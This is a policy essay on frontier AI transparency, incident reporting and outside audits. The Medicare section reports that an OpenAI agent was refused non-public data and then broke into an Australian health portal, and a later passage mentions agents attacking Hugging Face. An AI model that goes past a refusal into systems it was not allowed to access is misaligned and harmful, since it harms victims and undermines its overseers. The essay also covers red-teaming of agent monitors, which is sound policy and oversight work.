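Outsiders may need three kinds of information from a frontier developer: its safety framework, evaluation results, and incident reports. A framework describes how the company makes decisions, so the company can usually publish almost all of it. Evaluation results can include details that would help someone make a weapon. An incident report may reveal a flaw that the victim has not yet fixed, and it loses much of its value if it arrives a month late.

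What a law can require therefore depends on who receives the information. A regulator can read a dangerous test question in confidence, but no sensible law would make a company publish it. Secrecy has a cost, though, because with fewer readers there is less chance that someone will notice a mistake. This is one reasonable division:

| Disclosure | Public | Regulator | Trusted experts |
|---|---|---|---|
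| Safety framework | The whole text, with every omission marked | The same text without omissions | Parts that need specialist review |
| Evaluation results | Scores, methods, uncertainty and limitations | Everything, including hazardous details | Detailed threat models and test methods |
| Incidents | An account, once it is safe to publish one | Prompt notice, then updates | Technical details that help others protect themselves |

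If a model breaks into somebody's systems, the victim also needs to know, and sooner than the public does.

### The safety framework

Different readers of a public framework can find different problems. A customer can check whether the developer tests for a danger that worries her. An employee can notice when the company is not doing what the framework promises, which an official reading the same document would probably miss.

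Most details that make a framework checkable, such as the hours of testing and the results that would stop a release, would not help an attacker. But a precise account of how the company protects its model weights could help a thief, so the public version should omit it and say that something was left out and why.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, takes a similar approach. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Developers could keep sensitive material from the public but would have to give the regulator unredacted copies, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk (2026). The bill would also exempt assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests. Without a time limit on that exemption, the public might never learn whether the redactions were justified.

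### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

Readers depend on the model report to learn how a developer tested a particular model, but developers have had no widely used rules for describing tests in these reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological ability.

The three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist, noting what recent model reports had left out, and then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people also scored two real model reports with a nearly finished version, which helped the team find wording that readers understood differently. The final version has 28 criteria in six groups:

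| Group | Criteria | A question it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What score would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability? |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions were there, and who or what graded the answers? |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test? |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain is the score? |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well did human experts do? |
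| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong? |

Some criteria are alternatives. For example, one set applies if people grade the answers and another if a model does.

Each criterion has a "minimum" version worth half a point and a "full credit" version worth one point. On threat relevance, a report must at minimum state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges, justify them briefly, and disclose whether the developer chose them before or after the test. A developer that chooses them afterwards can set the danger threshold just above its own model's score.

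STREAM is voluntary, so neither its minimum version nor its full-credit version is a baseline obligation today. A legislature could make the minimum mandatory and require full credit only for a higher conformance tier.

A report can earn full marks under STREAM for a badly flawed test as long as it gives readers enough information to find the flaws, so a high score does not mean that the test was good or that the model is safe. The standard does not cover red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, or trials with human participants. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other risks, such as cyberattacks.

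### What three developers reported

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of their time and came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, and all three settled disagreements together. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object. All three had helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard.

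For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum, and for eight, at least one earned full credit. Reporting on individual tests was much worse. OpenAI's report met the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

No company met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

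Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. (One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison is rough.)

OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59 percent, on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. The easier format may have hidden progress. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so this was hardly concealment. But a sentence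 about how the format might affect the scores would have helped readers.

Anthropic reported on a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

Model reports may have improved since then, but some evidence points to a wider decline in openness. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index that gave AI developers an average of 40 points out of 100 for transparency, though the index covers much more than safety tests. The paper also discusses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by outsiders. Key parts of the risk assessment were blacked out, and outsiders still could not reproduce the tests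 behind the main safety claims.

Good reporting practices are much easier to combine than costly safeguards. A developer that has run a test already knows how many questions the test had and which safeguards were on, and McCaslin and colleagues found that many of the criteria could be met in a few sentences. A legislature could therefore reasonably require developers to disclose more than any one of these three reports did.

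### One result, reported three ways

The following invented result covers only some of STREAM's criteria, but it shows what each level of reporting adds. The bare score might read:

*The model scored 57 percent on Test L, a biology test.*

A reader can check almost nothing here. She does not know whether 57 percent is high or whether the test has anything to do with weapons. A minimum report would give her more:

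*Test L measures whether a model can solve laboratory problems for a novice who is trying to make a known virus. A low score would be strong evidence that it cannot. With its safeguards on, the model answered 57 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. Virologists averaged 61 percent. One question, with the virus's name removed, appears below with the model's answer.*

She can now judge from the sample whether the test concerns real laboratory work. She can also calculate the uncertainty. With 100 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 66 percent. It includes the virologists' average, so the developer cannot claim that its model is clearly worse than an expert. And since the safeguards were on, she may suspect that the model could do better without them. A full report would settle that:

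*The developer drew the 100 questions at random from a set of 160. Before the test, it recorded that a score below 50 percent would rule out the ability and that a higher score would require more tests. Twenty virologists answered questions in their own specialities. The model refused 15 questions, which the developer counted as wrong. A version without safeguards answered 68 correctly. The sample question is of average difficulty.*

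The score without safeguards is above the experts' average, so the minimum report had made the model look weaker than it was. The reader can also see that the developer's own rule requires more tests and look for them in the rest of the report. If they are missing, the developer has broken its rule. She still has to trust that the developer told the truth, unless somebody with access to the model has checked.

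### Who should see the details

The AI industry has its own view of how far evaluation results should travel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information into three "tiers", which are audiences rather than conformance tiers:

- The public should get the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers, should also get full threat models, detailed methods and detailed analysis.
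- Only the parties responsible for guarding against the risk should get specific weaknesses in a model, details of its training data and private test questions.

The Forum's public list, published in March 2025, includes one example question from each benchmark, with dangerous details removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all members at the time, but none of their three reports that spring included an example question. The baseline should require one because it takes little effort to provide and the industry's own body considers it safe to publish.

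STREAM asks developers to describe their elicitation techniques in the model report, while the Forum would share them only with trusted networks, because they could show attackers how to get more out of a model. The Forum acknowledges that many experts favour publication and suggests a compromise in which developers publish roughly how much effort the testers made, for instance in hours, and whether the model had tools. Developers should have to disclose at least that much, because a low score means little without it.

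The Canadian AI Safety Institute has proposed a shorter minimum list, meant for evaluations of every kind. In the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by government AI institutes, it asks evaluators to disclose five things:

- what the test is for and which uses of the model it applies to
- how the test works
- which model they tested, and with what settings
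- how uncertain and limited the results are
- any conflicts of interest

STREAM's checklist has no question about conflicts of interest. In the invented example, a reader might judge Test L differently if the developer had paid a contractor to write it and the contractor hoped for more work.

A sensible baseline would combine the Canadian list with an example question and a comparison with human experts, or an explanation of why that comparison isn't possible. It should apply to every test a developer uses to justify a release. The regulator could receive the rest of a full STREAM report in confidence. The law would also need to leave the regulator some judgement, because Reed and colleagues found that scoring reports was unavoidably subjective even with a detailed rubric, and sometimes had to settle disagreements by majority vote.

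### Four objections to disclosure

Some details of a biological test are dangerous to publish. Even a model's name can be sensitive if the results show that it gives harmful help and has weak safeguards. But if developers publish details only when the results are reassuring, readers will learn to treat missing details as a warning. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A law could apply this idea by requiring developers to publish evidence for reassuring claims, and to report alarming results in full to the regulator and in outline to the public.

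For details that must stay secret, STREAM asks the developer to show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and to include that body's statement in the model report. If not even a confidential reviewer can see the evidence, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, should not accept it as support for a claim that a model is safe enough to release. A regulator could apply the same rule, which would let the developer keep the evidence secret but not rely on it.

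Companies also want to protect trade secrets. This is a good reason to keep training data and expensive private tests out of public reports, but hardly a reason to withhold a confidence interval or the number of questions. McCaslin and colleagues consulted people at AI companies and removed or changed criteria that reviewers flagged as sensitive. A developer might call anything embarrassing a trade secret. Regulators can guard against this by comparing the public version with the full one, if they have the power to order publication.

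A third problem is that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. Test writers sometimes add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps detect whether a model has trained on the questions, but this does not keep the questions out of the training data. The Canadian institute therefore recommends withholding a large share of the questions, although evaluators disagree about how large. Secret questions also provide a check, because a model that does much better on the published ones has probably seen them before. A developer can still publish one example while keeping the others secret.

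Most people will not read the reports, but a few specialists can be enough to find what is missing. Reed and colleagues found the missing human comparison in the Gemini report by looking up published expert scores. A common format makes such work quicker, since gaps are easier to spot when every company answers the same questions. There is less evidence that such criticism changes what companies do. Even so, a published report commits the developer to an account it may later have to defend in court or to a regulator.

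### The Medicare intrusion

In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI was researching public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian government agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

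The intrusion happened on 18 June in California, early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that a minister gave to parliament, using Australian time throughout:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion by this date |
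| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the intrusion |

OpenAI had no legal duty in Australia to report the intrusion by its agent. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that such disclosures are still voluntary there, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a legal requirement. The government has promised one but, according to Piper Alderman, has not decided how quickly companies must report.

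### When should the clock start?

The deadline for reporting an incident is best counted from its discovery. Counting from the incident itself is unfair, because a company cannot report what it does not know, and counting from the end of the investigation lets a developer delay its report by investigating slowly. The law has to define discovery, however. It could be the moment when anyone working for the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened, even if the company has not yet worked out how.

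California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a safety incident. A federal draft of June 2026 did the same, according to Roll Call. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, cuts the time to 72 hours, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*. New York's RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour limit. Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days from discovery, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. It would also give the Department of Commerce 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents.

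Counting from 12 August, the different periods would have produced these deadlines for the Medicare intrusion:

| Time allowed | Deadline | How late OpenAI's email was |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 days |
| 7 days | 19 August | 22 days |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days |
| 48 hours | 14 August | 27 days |

OpenAI would have missed even the longest deadline by two weeks. The flaw remained unfixed in the meantime, so anyone else who found it could have exploited it.

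The strongest argument against a short deadline is that early reports are often wrong. OpenAI was reviewing billions of training and test runs and may have needed weeks to understand everything it found. But a first notice can be brief, and the Moran bill would let companies send an initial report and add to it later. OpenAI has since acted faster. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had notified the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). One example does not prove that 48 hours is always feasible, but 72 hours seems a reasonable baseline for a first notice.

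None of these deadlines would have shortened the longest delay. Of the 83 days between the intrusion and the email, 54 passed before OpenAI had documented what its agent had done. Kwon credited the faster notice in New South Wales to real-time monitoring, which sounds an alarm when a model uses the internet unexpectedly. A reporting deadline needs to come with a duty to monitor agents that can reach other people's systems, because a developer that does not look for incidents will have nothing to report.

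### Who must be told, and about what?

OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone read the message. The agency then rated the incident as low impact, and another eight days went by before the AI Safety Institute heard about it. A law should name an official contact who is on duty at all hours and can alert the rest of the government. The developer should notify the victim separately.

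Officials can have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet. On 18 September a senior Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without "mutual agreement". Waiting until the portal was secure made sense, but neither the developer nor an embarrassed agency should be able to postpone publication indefinitely. The law could require a public summary within, say, 30 days, and let the regulator extend the deadline if the flaw is still dangerous.

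A reporting deadline has no effect if the event does not count as an incident. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody and exposed no personal records as far as anyone knows, so a law that defined incidents by deaths or large financial losses would not cover it. Yet an agent that ignores a refusal and breaks into a government system is an important warning, whatever it finds there. Three of the FRONTIER Act's four reporting triggers require no harm. The Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers some near misses, including cases in which only luck prevented serious harm. An Australian government review of the Medicare case recommended considering mandatory reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.

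If the definition is too broad, however, the regulator will receive more reports than it can handle. If a developer runs a billion tests and one in a million shows odd behaviour, it would have to file 1,000 reports, most of them trivial. A better rule would require developers to report promptly whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's control, and to summarise lesser events periodically.

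Companies may also hesitate to report if regulators can use the report to fine them. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that an Australian parliamentary committee's final report recommends barring regulators from basing penalties on information that companies had to disclose about potential unauthorised activity. Regulators could still impose penalties based on their own independent investigations. This protection is a fair exchange for prompt reports, but it should not extend to companies that report late or conceal what they know.

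## Should assessment by outsiders be compulsory or a higher tier?

A disclosure duty relies on developers to report truthfully on their own tests. Outside assessors can check their reports, but "outside assessment" can mean a test of a model, an audit of the company, or continuous access to its staff and systems. Each can miss problems that another would find, so a law has to specify which it requires.

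### Testing, auditing and working inside the company

An outside tester gets access to a model, usually over the internet, and tries to make it do something dangerous. A successful attempt proves that the model has the ability, but a failed one shows only that the tester's team could not find it with the time and tools they had. The tester learns little about the company's other models or whether the company keeps its promises.

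An auditor reads records and interviews staff to check whether the developer did what its own policy or the law requires. She might discover that the developer released a model before finishing a compulsory test, but still learn nothing about how dangerous the model is.

Assessors with continuous access work inside the company for months or years, where they can watch training, read internal records and question engineers. They can notice problems in models before release and in models the company never releases. They also learn trade secrets and share an office with the people they judge, which makes confidentiality and independence harder to protect.

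Suppose a developer promises to test every model for hacking skills before its engineers use it, but the engineers start using one a week early. A tester who receives the finished model would never know. An annual auditor might discover the early use from the dates in the logs, but up to a year later. An assessor who works in the developer's offices could object that week.

Outsiders can also review a developer's written argument that its risks are low, which takes less access than any of these. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. A reviewer can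 expose weak reasoning like this, but usually can't tell what evidence the developer left out.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell people how much they can rely on an audit. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What an assessor might conclude | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
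| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs; interviews across departments | She reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems in areas she did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has not hidden any training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
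| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, assessors take much of what the company tells them on trust. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other professions would not call this an audit, but they would make it the minimum for frontier AI because assessors can already do it and it provides better evidence than self-assessment. Their near-term goal for the most advanced companies is AAL-2, where assessors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use.

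A correct finding about one product can mislead people about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal system without the usual safeguards. An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT would probably have missed that danger, however carefully the assessor worked.

Cost is a poor reason to exempt large developers from AAL-2. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue, and $5 million a year would be 1 percent. Cost is a better reason to exempt a frontier developer with $10 million in revenue, because the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost 3 percent of its revenue.

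A higher assurance level makes an audit's findings more certain but does not make the requirement stricter. After three years of full access, an auditor could be sure that a developer blocks 95 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks, as it promised, but she would need a substantive standard to say whether 95 percent is enough. This is why Brundage and colleagues want audits to go beyond a company's own policy. A legislature can require auditors to verify companies' claims now, but it can require them to judge adequacy only where a sound standard exists.

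### Three designs for a legal duty

Illinois's annual audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Lawyers describe the scope of these audits differently. Levi and colleagues say the auditor checks compliance with the act's obligations and assesses the company's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes a narrower duty that covers only the section on safety frameworks. The auditor would not have to check whether the company reported its incidents on time under the narrower reading.

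The auditor should at least have good access to documents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. A summary by Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, the public, the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general get a summary and a redacted report.

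Officials who see only a redacted report cannot judge whether the redactions hide a serious problem. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits from 2026 and let the attorney general see the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature. Sending the unredacted report automatically would be even better, because officials may not know there is anything to ask for.

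An annual audit can also come too late. If the auditor visits every January and a developer releases a model in February, she won't look at that release for eleven months. California's November proposal avoids this by requiring independent testing and verification through training, development and deployment. In his September order, the governor had even asked experts whether companies should have to host a verifier on site, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

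California does not currently require developers to obtain an audit, but according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit may reduce a company's legal liability for harm. The prospect of lower liability gives companies a reason to choose an optional tier. It will appeal most to companies that expect to pass, which may not be the ones that most need an audit.

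An unusual clause in Anthropic's draft federal bill would require outside evaluators to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, according to Baker Botts. This would protect evaluators as well as the public, since a developer could hardly blame an evaluator for obeying the law. But the clause covers only emergencies, so it might not require an evaluator to report that a safeguard was gradually getting worse.

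### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The companies have carried out these promises differently.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company hardware and roughly the internal access that its own risk assessors have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute redactions without revealing the redacted text.

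Anthropic's other assessors have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out many of the terms. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI concedes that this work is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

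Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

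ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and says more embedded assessments will follow. But none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices, which thezvi considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator.

Short visits limit what assessors can examine. The three researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face had six days on site over three visits. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. A law that required "access" without setting a minimum duration could leave other assessors with the same problem.

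Longer access creates a risk of leaks. The companies worry that embedded staff will take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The precautions under discussion include having company employees watch the assessors work and limiting an assessor to one developer at a time. Having employees watch would discourage staff from speaking freely, and METR wants private interviews. The limit to one developer at a time might make an assessor more dependent on that developer. Anthropic uses a less restrictive precaution with METR, under which METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

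The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. Any duty to admit assessors should come with security requirements for them.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but says the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner works for the government, and the bank does not select her, negotiate her access or decide whether she may return.

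### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them, CalMatters reported. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR disclosed that it let companies withdraw from the project silently and set a relatively high bar for resisting redactions, partly to protect its relationships with them. It also refrained from making some unflattering claims. These admissions do not prove that METR's main findings were wrong, and an assessor with something to hide would probably not have volunteered them.

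METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need the developers' money, but it still needs their permission for access. A law that changes who pays assessors but lets developers refuse them access would therefore solve only part of the problem.

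Payment can compromise an assessor's independence. Anthropic will pay Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate it. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from evaluators argues that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but a critical report could put far more of Accenture's revenue at risk than the assessment fee.

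The simplest remedy is to fix the fee in advance, so that the assessor earns the same whatever she finds, and to bar her from selling the developer other services. But if she expects to earn $1 million a year for ten years, she still has $10 million to lose by offending her client. Limits on how much of an assessor's income can come from one developer would help, though they are hard to meet with so few developers.

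A second remedy is for the state to assign the assessor, which California's November report suggests considering. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient assessor or drop a strict one. Officials would need to match the assessor's skills to the task, and a developer should be able to object to a real conflict of interest, such as an assessor who also advises its main rival.

Developers could also pay into a common fund that hires the assessors. If eight developers each contributed $2 million a year, the fund would have $16 million, enough for two $1 million audits of each company. Brundage and colleagues would require an independent source of payment at AAL-3, but not at the two lower levels. A regulator or an independent board should control the fund, because developers who ran it would still be choosing their own assessors.

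Financial auditing provides evidence on whether such remedies work. Companies still pay their own auditors, but after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and created a board, the PCAOB, to inspect auditors. Some countries refused to let the board inspect auditors on their territory. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in those countries with auditors open to inspection. Those open to inspection were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls and to doubt publicly whether a client would survive. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result supports the similar "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI.

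The best evidence about payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other experts repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less.

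The researchers made all these changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the common fund. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and it is easier to remeasure a chimney than to reassess a company's judgement about catastrophic risk. An AI regulator could still have a second team repeat a sample of each assessor's capability tests and reread some of the records behind the assessor's report.

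### Audits from the start, or later?

Companies that would have to pay for audits say it is too early to require them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous, secure assessments. CCIA, a technology trade group, has argued that no credible audit ecosystem exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions. On this view, developers should declare their own compliance for a few years while assessors gain experience and standards bodies agree on methods.

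This is a strong argument against requiring AAL-3 next year, but not against requiring much smaller exercises. In March 2026, METR described how one employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it described a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities. Both companies employ some of the field's best-paid specialists, who presumably wanted their monitoring to work. If one or two outsiders can find new faults in three weeks, self-declaration is missing problems that the assessors available now could catch.

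A legislature that relies on voluntary access in the meantime has to accept whatever terms the companies offer, and the companies can withdraw those terms within days. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's position had apparently changed. Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denies seeking approval over full reports.

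For large developers, the baseline should include two kinds of outside assessment from the start. One is a time-limited test of each major model, roughly at AAL-1, including models used only internally. The other is an annual audit of facts that assessors can already check, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised and reported its incidents on time. The audit can leave out judgements about whether safeguards are sufficient until standards improve. The most advanced developers should move to AAL-2 as soon as enough teams can assess at that level.

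Smaller frontier developers could begin with self-declaration, as long as the regulator can order an outside test when a model looks dangerous. The public would have less assurance about these companies, but a compulsory annual audit could cost some of them more than the rest of their safety work.

Permanent teams of outside assessors inside every company belong in a higher tier for now. Anthropic hosts six assessors. If eight developers each did the same, they would occupy 48 specialists who might otherwise test several companies' models. Regulators also have little experience of which access rules work. Regulators should still be able to place a team inside a company after a serious incident, when the assessors know what to look for and the company has the most reason to limit what they see.

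Whatever level of outside assessment a law requires, it should bar developers from vetoing findings and require all assessors to publish a list of what they could not examine. Otherwise, a three-week test of one product and a three-year investigation of the whole company could both be described to the public as "independently assessed".

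## How should requirements move from optional to mandatory, and back?

A law could require yearly audits of simple facts now, but deeper assessments have to wait until there are enough skilled teams to do them. If a standard does not specify who decides when a requirement should become mandatory or optional, and on what evidence, an optional requirement may stay optional because nobody is responsible for changing it. Likewise, a compulsory test can stay in force long after it has stopped being informative.

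Existing laws and company policies use four mechanisms to move requirements between optional and mandatory. Ministers can add a requirement by regulation, a formal standard can replace a code of practice, officials can review the rules on a schedule, or a duty can take effect automatically when a model reaches a stated capability.

### Adding duties by regulation

The British law on connected devices began with three duties, and ministers can add more without a new Act of Parliament. Section 1 of the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* lets the Secretary of State specify security requirements in regulations. According to the official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, a minister can use this power only to protect or enhance the security of connectable products available to UK consumers, or of the people who use them.

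Suppose the government wanted a fourth duty, to encrypt personal data. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. Officials choose the requirement and consult manufacturers.
2. The minister drafts regulations that state the duty and the companies and products it covers.
3. Both Houses of Parliament vote on the draft. Section 2 of the 2022 Act requires their approval for a new requirement, but not for changes of wording that leave a requirement's effect the same.
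4. Manufacturers get time to prepare, and then the duty takes effect.

The last step took a year for the first three duties, from 29 April 2023 to 29 April 2024, according to *PSTI (Product Security) regime*. Removing a duty takes the same vote as adding one.

When an Act lets a minister change requirements by regulation, Parliament can normally only accept or reject the regulations, so it has less influence over their wording than over a bill's. A minister could also use the power to weaken the rules. But the government can respond to new evidence without finding time for a new Act. An AI law could give ministers this power and limit it to listed subjects, such as testing, security and incident reporting.

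### A code of practice that gives way to a standard

The EU made the duties mandatory first and left the methods of meeting them voluntary. Developers of models with systemic risk must already evaluate them and reduce the risks, but the AI Act lets them rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard for the same duties exists. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the Official Journal, companies could follow that instead, and the code would lose its main purpose.

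The duty binds companies throughout this process, and only the evidence that a regulator accepts would change. Drafters also see which parts of the code worked before they write the standard. But the Act sets no date for the standard to replace the code, and the Commission has not yet asked for a standard on general-purpose models, so the temporary code could last for years.

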